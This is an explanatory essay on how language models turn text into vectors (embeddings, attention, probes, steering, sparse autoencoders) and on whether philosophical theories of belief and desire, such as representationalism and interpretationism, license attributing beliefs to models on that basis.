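# Whether Vector Representations in Language Models Support Attributing Beliefs and Desires

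## How a language model turns words and context into vectors

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and computes, for every word or word-piece in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such programs. The program turns each piece of text into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and revises that vector many times based on the surrounding text before it computes a prediction. Researchers have learned to tell from these vectors whether a noun is plural, whether a film review is favourable, and roughly where a city lies. Some have looked for a pattern that tracks whether a sentence is true. If such a pattern exists, the model could be said to believe the sentences its vectors mark as true. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that would be literally correct or only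 a convenient way of talking.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give several reasons to care whether language models have beliefs and desires. People explain one another's behavior by beliefs and desires, and they will be inclined to explain chatbots' behavior the same way, even if the explanation is only a metaphor. One important account of harm ties it to the frustration of desires, so people might be able to wrong a system that has desires. And much of the worry about powerful AI pursuing goals at odds with humanity's depends on the assumption that such systems can have goals.

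### Tokens, embeddings and word arithmetic

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. It stores a table with one starting vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. The embedding for "cat" is the same whether "the" or "black" comes before it.

Vectors for words are older than today's models, and became widely known through word2vec, a piece of software from Google. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained two simple networks on very large bodies of text. One predicts a word from the four words on either side of it. The other, skip-gram, takes a word and predicts its neighbours. Nobody told either network what any word means. The vectors are whatever numbers make the predictions come out well, and words that keep similar company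 end up with similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Here v · w is the dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and |v| is the length of v. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In a famous example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". Mikolov and colleagues built a test of 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar in this form. In one comparison, skip-gram vectors gave the correct answer to 55 percent of the meaning questions and 59 percent of the grammar questions. A follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), reports that "Madrid" minus "Spain"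 plus "France" is closest to "Paris". These examples suggested that the difference between two vectors represents a meaning, such as "female instead of male" or "capital of", that can be added to the vector for another word.

That picture needs correcting because the search excludes the words of the question, as Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed those words as answers and found that the nearest word was the starting word ("king", in the example) 93 percent of the time and the added word ("woman") another 5 percent. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that accuracy on the original test fell from 0.74 to 0.21 once the software could return an input word. It then mostly produced answers like "man is to king as woman is to king".

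The difference between the vectors for two related words is often short compared with the vectors themselves, so adding it to "king" gives a vector still close to "king". If "queen" happens to be the closest other word, excluding "king" from the possible answers yields "queen" whether or not the arithmetic contributed anything. For plurals, Linzen got 70 percent right by ignoring the difference and returning the starting word's nearest neighbour, and 45 percent by subtracting the difference instead of adding it. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) identifies the main problem as the differences themselves, which vary too much from one word pair to the next to support the arithmetic.

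Some regularity survives, since the standard method in Linzen's tests always beat the versions that left out the difference between word vectors. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) trace this regularity to co-occurrence, or how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. Their mathematical model of word statistics reproduces the pattern, which persists even when all the word pairs that exemplify the relation are deleted from the corpus. Regular geometry can therefore come from facts about which words appear together, so on its own it is weak evidence that a system believes anything about kings.

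Word2vec gives each spelling one vector, so "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about a river as in one about a mortgage. A program has to distinguish the two meanings to continue both sentences sensibly.

### Attention

The standard way to turn words and context into vectors is with a transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. One half of the original transformer processed the source sentence, and the other produced the translation. Most current language models use only a version of the second half.

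The operation that brings in context is attention. At each position in the text the program multiplies the current vector by three matrices of learned numbers, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The three products are a query, a key and a value. The program takes the dot product of the query at one position with the key at that position and at every earlier one. A large dot product means a close match. It then divides each result by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and very large scores hold up learning. The softmax function turns the scaled scores s₁, s₂ and so on into positive weights that add up to 1:

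weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Finally the program multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

and the program adds the result to the vector that already stood at the position.

Attention can be computed by hand when each vector has only two numbers. In this example, "bank" is (1, 1), "river" is (3, 0) and "money" is (0, 3), where the first number stands loosely for landscape and the second for finance. All three matrices are identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, so each word's query, key and value equal its vector. In the text "river bank", the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key for "river" is 1×3 + 1×0 = 3, and with its own key it is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. Dividing by √2 gives scores of 2.12 and 1.41, which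 softmax turns into weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. The weighted sum of values is 0.67×(3, 0) + 0.33×(1, 1), or about (2.34, 0.33). Adding this to the original (1, 1) gives "bank" a new vector of about (3.34, 1.33). In "money bank", the same steps give about (1.33, 3.34). One round of attention has therefore given "bank" a different vector in each text, although its embedding was the same in both.

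Word order also affects the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues set the score for every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so information moves only forwards through the text. In "bank river", no earlier word affects the vector at "bank", so it becomes (2, 2), which is as neutral between the two senses as before.

Unlike identity matrices, which leave vectors unchanged, the learned matrices W_Q and W_K determine which tokens match which, and W_V determines what information a match passes along. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where information comes from is separate from what information moves. A transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices. The 2017 system had eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers rather than the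 full 512. Different heads can track different relations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, mention agreement between subject and verb, and the link from a pronoun to its noun, as when "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" refers to the class. Because the attention formula alone takes no account of the distance between tokens or their order, Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a vector, made from sine and cosine waves, that encodes the token's position.

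After attention comes a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the 2017 design, the feed-forward step expands each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces every negative number with zero, and compresses the result back to 512. An attention step followed by a feed-forward step makes one layer. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers.

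### The residual stream and the next token

Each step adds its output to the existing vector, so the vector at any position is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers pass information to each other. What an early layer adds stays in the stream until another layer subtracts it, so a much later layer can use it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

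They also point out that the stream's axes are arbitrary. If one rotated every vector in the stream and adjusted the matrices to match, the model would behave exactly as before. An individual entry therefore does not have to mean anything. The first number stood for landscape in the toy example, but in a real model a property such as plurality will usually be spread over many entries, so researchers have to look for combinations of entries.

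Finally, the program multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In our toy example, the vocabulary has two possible continuations, "mud" with output vector (1, 0) and "loan" with (0, 1). After "river bank", the scores are 3.34 for "mud" and 1.33 for "loan", which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. After "money bank", the probabilities are reversed. Without attention, each word would have a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the prediction depends only on the final vector at the last position, so earlier text can affect the next token only through that vector. To write a longer passage, the program selects a probable token, appends it to the text and runs again.

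### Weights, activations and training

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which make up the embeddings, the attention and feed-forward matrices, and the output vectors. Its activations are the vectors it computes from a particular text, such as the (3.34, 1.33) at "bank". A new conversation produces new activations but doesn't change the weights. This difference matters for attributing beliefs because a person who believes that Paris is the capital of France still believes it while asleep, and only the weights persist in that way in a model. Goldstein and Levinstein locate learned knowledge in the weights, but they propose the activations as the states that refer to things and can be true or false.

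Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model receives the start of an existing passage and computes probabilities for the next token. It then incurs a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a lower probability means a larger penalty. In the toy case, the penalty would be 0.13 if "mud" followed "river bank" and 2.14 if "loan" did. An optimisation procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. According to Millière and Buckner, the training text often runs to trillions of words from websites, books, articles and code. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

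Post-training turns the pretrained model into a chatbot. Developers first train it on selected examples of prompts with good responses. People or other AI systems then rate the model's responses, and more training makes highly rated kinds of response more probable. In these standard procedures, the penalties and ratings apply to the model's outputs, so any order in its internal vectors arose because it helped those outputs score well.

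### Directions and superposition

Suppose that, across many sentences, activations for plural nouns differ from activations for singular nouns by roughly the same vector. Moving along that vector then corresponds to a change from singular to plural, so researchers call its direction a plural direction and call the property of being plural a feature. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of activations.

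Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, on which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and others that place the numbers they use for addition on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also judges the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well over a useful range. The weak form has plenty of support, but it is hard to say what would refute it, because failing to find one feature as a direction does not show that no other features are directions.

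Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place within it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. In one of their examples, GloVe, another set of word vectors, scored 75 percent on one collection of analogies and under 30 percent on a larger one. In another, researchers studying two language models found a direction for country and capital, which often appear together in text, but none for company and chief executive, which appear together less often. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. All these qualifications apply to a report that some model has a "truth direction".

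A model presumably needs many more features than its vectors have entries. Superposition makes this possible: a space of d dimensions can hold more than d features if their directions need not be exactly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active much of the time, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, networks of this kind began to store more features than they had dimensions. In a version with twenty features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared in opposed pairs, with one feature's vector the exact negative of the other's.

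When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with one another. For example, five directions spaced evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a strength of 1 produces a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbouring direction, even when the neighbouring features are absent. These errors seldom add up if few features are active at once, and setting small or negative values to zero can remove many of them.

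Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how far this can go. They separate two claims that others had run together. Linear representation says that the activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Linear accessibility means that each feature has a second vector bᵢ, the probe vector, whose dot product with f equals zᵢ to within a small error. If at most k of the m features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to satisfy both conditions, so for a fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the decoding doesn't have to be linear, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, which is far fewer when k is large.

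Their proof also shows that the vector that stores a feature can differ from the vector that recovers it. Suppose the feature "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has the vector (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Both probes recover their features perfectly, although neither points in the same direction as its feature's vector. Each gives 0 for the other feature because it is at right angles to that feature's vector. So a researcher who finds a vector that detects truth may not have found the vector the model would have to add to represent a sentence as true.

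### Reading the vectors

The simplest instrument for reading activations is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced as a way to see what each layer of a network contributes. A researcher runs the model on many labelled texts, records the activation h at a chosen layer and position, and fits a small classifier that receives nothing but h:

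p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The vector w and the number b are learned from the labelled examples, the model's own weights stay fixed, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text has the property. For the toy model, w = (1, −1) and b = 0 give p = 0.88 for "landscape sense" at "river bank" and p = 0.12 at "money bank". A simpler method averages the activations for each class and subtracts one average from the other. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on true and false statements to define a factuality direction. This direction depended on layer and prompt. The directions found when the model was told to lie and when it was told to be honest started out nearly parallel, but pointed almost opposite ways by the later layers.

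A probe may score well because of what it learned in training, not because of what the network represents. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews safeguards against this. One is to probe a randomised version of the network for comparison, since a classifier can often extract a surprising amount from it. Another is the control task, in which the researcher assigns labels at random, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is the gap between its accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity, which is a main reason to prefer linear probes.

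Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. If "mud" and "loan" both had the output vector (1, 1) in the toy model, each would score 4.67 after either "river bank" or "money bank", and each would have a probability of 0.5. The probe would work exactly as well as before, but the difference it detects would have no effect on the model's output. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the method.

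Probes need labels, and so find only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders search without them. Such a network learns to rebuild each activation from a longer list of numbers z, nearly all of which are zero for any given text:

z = max(0, W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d z + b_d

In the common form, training minimises |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z, which forces most of them to zero. Each column of W_d is then a candidate direction, and researchers work out what it stands for by collecting the texts that activate it. In a small model, one such feature responded to words beginning with "w". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the method's use on models with billions of weights to mid-2024. It lists several known faults, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and sets of features that change when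 training starts from a different random seed. This dependence on the seed makes it hard to treat the features from any one training run as the single correct list of a model's concepts.

### Altering the vectors

To find out whether a vector matters to the output, researchers change it and run the rest of the computation. Steering adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

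In the original toy model, adding 2 × (−1, 1) to the "river bank" activation gives (1.34, 3.33), which makes "loan" the likely next word even though the text still contains "river". In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues recount that when the researchers increased the feature's strength, the model began to write more about the bridge.

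Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run of the same model. Copying the activation from "money bank" into the run on "river bank" changes the toy model's prediction to the one it makes for "money bank". Yang and colleagues used the technique on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta. They ran the model with instructions to be honest and with instructions to lie, then replaced the output of individual attention heads in the honest run with the average output of the same heads in the lying run. Most heads had little or no effect on the answer, but a handful in the middle layers had a large effect. Patching an equal number of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing.

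Researchers can also delete information from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which removing grammatical number damaged a model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, which is strong evidence that the model had been using that information. Such experiments can show that an output depends on a vector, but they don't by themselves settle what the vector is about or whether a psychological term applies to it.

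### Belief, desire and what would count as having them

Belief, desire and intention have fairly settled meanings in philosophy. A belief is a state of taking something to be true, such as that the shop is open. A desire is a state of wanting something to be the case, such as wanting there to be milk in the house. An intention is a commitment to a course of action, such as walking to the shop after lunch, and it normally draws on both beliefs and desires. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because each relates a subject to a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. For example, "Sam believes that it is raining" and "Sam hopes that it is raining" report different attitudes to the same proposition.

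Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world and is mistaken if it does not. A desire that does not match the world is not mistaken for that reason, and the person who has it is disposed to change the world instead. This sense of "direction" is unrelated to directions among activations. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket does not match the shopper's list, he bought the wrong things, but if it does not match the detective's list, the list is wrong. The two lists may contain exactly the same words, so the words alone do not determine which list is which. Similarly, a vector alone may not determine whether it represents a belief or a desire.

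Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as 0.7 that it will rain. Herrmann and Levinstein describe two ways of measuring credences in people. One is to offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which the person prefers. The other is to ask for a credence x in a proposition and pay by the Brier score, which gives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition turns out true and 1 − x² if it turns out false. If the person's real credence is c, the expected payment changes with x at the rate 2(c − x), so it is highest when x = c. Neither method works for a language model, since it cannot receive the money and may not care about it. A next-token probability can't simply be used as a credence either, because the 0.88 for "mud" measures how likely the word is to follow the words before it, not how likely it is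 that there is any mud.

Researchers can inspect all of a model's internal numbers, a kind of access they largely lack with people. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a way in which it tags sentences as true or false and uses the tag to compute its output. A vector can do much less than this and still carry information that the model uses. In the toy model, the vector at "bank" after attention carries information about the preceding word, a probe can recover that information, and the prediction depends on it. Yet hardly anyone would say that those two numbers are a belief about rivers. A thermometer also carries information about temperature without having beliefs about it. This leaves the question of when a vector that carries information is also a belief.

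## What would make an internal vector a belief or a desire

Whether a vector could be a belief depends on what beliefs are. On some theories, a belief is a state inside the believer, so a vector could be one. On others, a belief is a pattern in what the believer does or tends to do, so a vector could at most help produce that pattern.

### Inner states and patterns of behaviour

Representationalism, whose best-known defenders include Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, is the view that beliefs are inner states. On this view, believing that there is milk in the house requires an internal state that represents milk in the house and has the right effects on the rest of the system. The effects matter because a belief and a desire can have the same content. A person who wants milk in the house and thinks there is none goes to the shop, while a person who believes there is some makes tea. So a researcher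 who finds a vector that represents milk in the house still has to find out how it affects the rest of the model.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough, whatever goes on inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein take their definitions of belief and desire from Robert Stalnaker. On his account, desiring something means tending to do what would achieve it if one's beliefs were true. Believing something means tending to do what would satisfy one's desires if this belief and one's other beliefs were true. Each state is defined in terms of the other, so an interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together.

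Behaviour alone is compatible with many combinations of beliefs and desires. A man who takes an umbrella on a grey morning may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off, or he may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. Davidson proposed narrowing the options with a principle of charity, under which the interpreter starts by assuming that the subject's beliefs are mostly true. In David Lewis's version, which Herrmann and Levinstein also describe, the interpreter should attribute the errors that we would have made with the same evidence and training. The two versions could give different results for a language model. If a company trained a model only on astrology manuals, Lewis's principle would favour attributing astrological beliefs to it, however false they are.

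Lewis also gave the interpreter more evidence than Davidson did. As Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while Lewis's knows every physical fact about a man, Karl, and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers proposes a computational version, in which the interpreter works out a network's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis's problem was a thought experiment because nobody has that much information about a brain, but researchers have nearly all of the corresponding information about a language model they can inspect.

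Dispositionalism is closely related to interpretationism. On this view, to believe that the shop is open is to be disposed to behave as if it is open. The disposition has to be reasonably stable, which makes it difficult to attribute beliefs to models whose answers change with the wording of the question. Chalmers suggests treating such cases like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief either way.

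These theories can have different implications for systems that behave identically. Suppose two programs give the same answer to every question about the streets of a town, but one computes its answers from a stored map and the other looks them up in an enormous table of questions and answers. Davidson's interpreter has to attribute the same beliefs to both. A representationalist can attribute beliefs about the town to the first program and deny them to the second, but would need to look inside the programs to tell them apart.

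Even for a representationalist, an activation could only be a short-lived belief, since only the weights persist. Chalmers calls lasting attitudes dispositional and momentary ones occurrent, and thinks "judgment" may be a better name than "belief" for the occurrent kind.

### Information, use and error

Representationalists must explain how an internal state comes to be about anything. Chalmers finds two principles in most theories of mental content. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. For instance, certain neurons represent edges at a particular angle because they fire when such edges are present. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on its effects. If strengthening a vector makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, that is some evidence that the vector represents cats.

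Probes test what information a vector carries and interventions test how the model uses it, so each of these main experimental methods relies on a theory of content. Neither theory seems to be enough alone. Explaining content by information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy, which do not trigger a detector the way an edge does. Explaining it by use works better for abstract ideas but often leaves unclear exactly what a state represents. Chalmers notes that theories increasingly combine the two.

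Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the information principle exact with a standard measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how widely its probability is spread over its possible values, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains given Y. In the toy model from the previous section, suppose that "river" and "money" are equally likely to come before "bank", so the entropy of that word is 1 bit. The activation at "bank" differs between the two cases, so the entropy of the word given the activation is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If "river" or "money" comes after "bank" instead, the activation is (2, 2) either way and carries no information about which word follows.

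Mutual information is symmetrical, so the word "river" carries as much information about the activation as the activation carries about the word, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the word represents the activation. Yetman therefore adds three conditions about use: the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. For example, a paper map of Toronto carries information about both the city's streets and the ink at the factory that printed it. A traveller who navigates by the map does nothing that depends on facts about the ink, so for that traveller the map represents only the streets. Yetman offers the conditions as jointly sufficient for representation, but doesn't claim that all of them are necessary or that a state that meets them is a belief.

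The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed information and use as criteria for probes of linguistic properties, and adds that the state must be able to misrepresent. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a theatre's smoke machine is not a mistake about fire in the way a false belief is. Strict versions of the information criterion have trouble allowing for such mistakes. According to Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1, which leaves no room for error. His solution, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, was to fix a state's content by the information it carried by the end of a learning period. If the state later occurs when that content is false, it misrepresents.

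Chalmers thinks any theory of content must allow for error, but doubts that this requirement helps settle what a particular state represents. Herrmann and Levinstein think it adds nothing to their criteria for belief, since a model that tags sentences as true or false could always tag one wrongly. But calling a tag wrong presupposes that it was supposed to match whether the sentence is true. Likewise, if a researcher copies the "money bank" activation into a run on "river bank", the result is an error only if the activation was supposed to reflect the preceding word.

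### What training gives a vector the function of doing

On teleological theories, what a state is supposed to do depends on its function, which depends on its history. In the philosopher Karen Neander's standard example, toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured toads with these states because they caught more flies, so the states have the function of responding to such objects and therefore represent them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give configurations of weights functions, as natural selection does for biological states. An optimisation procedure keeps the configurations that reduce the penalty and changes the ones that don't, and a configuration's function is what it contributed to reducing the penalty. They consider it irrelevant that mutations are random while training adjusts weights towards a lower penalty,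 since natural selection and training are both optimisation processes that separate normal from abnormal working.

The harder issue is which function training gives these states. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but still doubt that a base model's states are beliefs. A belief is correct only if it is true. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Pretraining adjusts a model's states to predict text, so the standard of correctness for those states is how well they predict. If most of the training text repeats the myth that red enrages bulls, a state that represents red as enraging bulls helps with prediction and is correct by that standard. Hofweber and colleagues extend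 the argument to language models that contain an accurate world model, because the accuracy still matters only as a means of predicting text.

Part of this objection has a good reply. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people track the truth about many things, even though evolution favours reproduction and truth is at best a means to it. Similarly, the toad's states have the function of detecting prey only because detecting prey helped toads to survive. If tracking the world helps a model predict text, some of its states could acquire the function of tracking the world in the same way. But this reply works only where writers are mostly right. On the subject of bulls, training favours a state that tracks what people write.

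Hofweber and colleagues allow that some models may have beliefs. When human raters reward truthful answers in post-training, the internal states that contribute to those answers may acquire truth as part of their standard of correctness, and so become beliefs. A camera that keeps a model's states responsive to its surroundings might have the same effect, and so might training on text that someone selected because it was true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true, so the connection between reward and truth may be too loose to make these states beliefs.

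Their account has the strange consequence that examining a model's vectors cannot settle whether it has beliefs. The account distinguishes text that someone chose for its truth from text that merely happens to be true. Two companies could train models on the same true text and end up with identical weights, even if only one company chose the text for its truth. Only that company's model would have a claim to beliefs, and no probe or intervention could detect the difference, because it lies entirely in the models' histories.

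### Why representation falls short of belief

Goldstein and Levinstein set out five conditions from the philosophical literature on representation and argue that language models satisfy all of them. One condition is that the internal states carry information about the world, and probes suggest that they do. Another is that the states cause the system's behaviour. As evidence, they cite interventions and research that traced the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that features for rhyming words were active before the model wrote the line that ended in them.

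Another condition, from Fodor, is that the states should affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. In one cited study, researchers gave GPT-4 stories about an improvised object and asked how far it counted as a mop. As with human participants, problems with the object's physical structure or with how someone used it affected the answers more than problems with the maker's or user's purpose. The researchers did not conclude that GPT-4 builds causal models, because they had examined only its answers.

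Structural theories require relations among the states to mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. GPT-3, trained only on text, could match blue shades to their numerical colour codes after seeing just a few examples for red shades. This evidence again comes from answers, but another group compared the vectors for colour words directly and found that their arrangement partly matched how similar people judge the colours to be. Structure alone cannot determine what the states represent, because different sets of things can have the same structure. The last condition is selection, which training provides if the teleological argument works.

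A system can meet these conditions to varying degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little, and think that language models meet them much better. They also mention contrary evidence, such as models' failures on simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what other people know.

Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein do not infer that the models believe or want anything. Nearly every theory of belief and desire combines internal representations with dispositions to act, and a system with excellent representations could still behave too haphazardly to be pursuing anything. For an interpretationist, such behaviour would rule out beliefs. It is also a problem for a representationalist like Fodor, who counts a state as a belief only if it works together with desires to produce behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein see promising signs in programs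 that write software over many steps, since these break a task into parts, test the result and revise the plan when it fails. However, users set the goals, and several layers of training and instruction influence the behaviour without a clear order of priority. They leave the question open, and expect it to be easier for representationalists to settle because researchers can see everything inside the model.

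### Four criteria for a belief-like vector

Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria for belief in particular: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to some degree, and they think that the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

Accuracy requires a probe's readings of the representation to be mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. Those beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well, and a representation that was usually wrong could not do that. The test uses settled statements like "Paris is the capital of France", which excludes most of philosophy and forecasts about the economy. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on a test like this. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on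 common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in negated ones. Negations are easy to add to a test, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. For example, "true and easy to check online" will coincide with "true" on almost any list of statements whose truth values researchers know.

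Coherence means the readings fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and a sentence and its negation should get opposite readings. If the readings are credences, they should obey the laws of probability. The same method should work on compounds, such as two facts joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues built a search method around this idea in 2022, but it was fragile to changes in the wording of negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein attribute this to how many things other than truth are coherent. For instance, a vector that tracked what is true in an imaginary world where Paris is in Italy would pass the test.

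Hofweber and colleagues would not expect a base model to be coherent, because its training text contains many contradictions and a model that learned the text faithfully would reproduce them. They would call such a model arational, like a toaster, and reserve "irrational" for systems that ought to be coherent but aren't.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading a representation should work across subjects. A researcher can fit a probe on statements about cities and then try it on statements about numbers or plants. If true statements about cities lie toward one end of a direction and true statements about plants lie toward the other, the representation fails, even though each subject has a direction that separates true from false. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence of failure in 2023, when the apparent direction of truth could differ even between positive and negated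 statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement, because a representation that differs unpredictably from sentence to sentence is of little help to an interpreter. A model that failed it might still track the truth in a piecemeal way.

The use test requires the model's output to depend on the representation in a way that suits a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. It recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model recommends the newspaper. The change makes sense if the activation was a belief about umbrellas. A representation could fail this test while passing the others. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe on a model of a board game might recover the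 past moves from the activations and work out the position using rules the probe learned in its own training. The probe would be accurate even though the model never represented the position.

Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If someone changes a representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next verb should change from "are" to "is". The expected effect of changing a belief depends on the model's aims, and a model that aimed to deceive would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one. Herrmann and Levinstein rely on a general expectation that performance will improve as beliefs become truer. Yetman objects to tying representation to success. Someone who consistently reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will get lost every time, but is still using a map of Toronto. So a reliable, intelligible change in output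 after an intervention seems to be better evidence than a fall in performance that the model uses a representation.

### Believing, accepting and supposing

A state could do well on these criteria and still not be a belief. People can suppose things they don't believe. For example, someone might suppose that it is raining and conclude that, if it is, the match will be off. Philosophers also distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as a premise for some purpose. An engineer may accept that a surface has no friction while doing a calculation, then drop the premise afterwards. People can usually choose what to accept, but the engineer can't decide to believe that the surface has no friction. Beliefs also persist from one task to the next.

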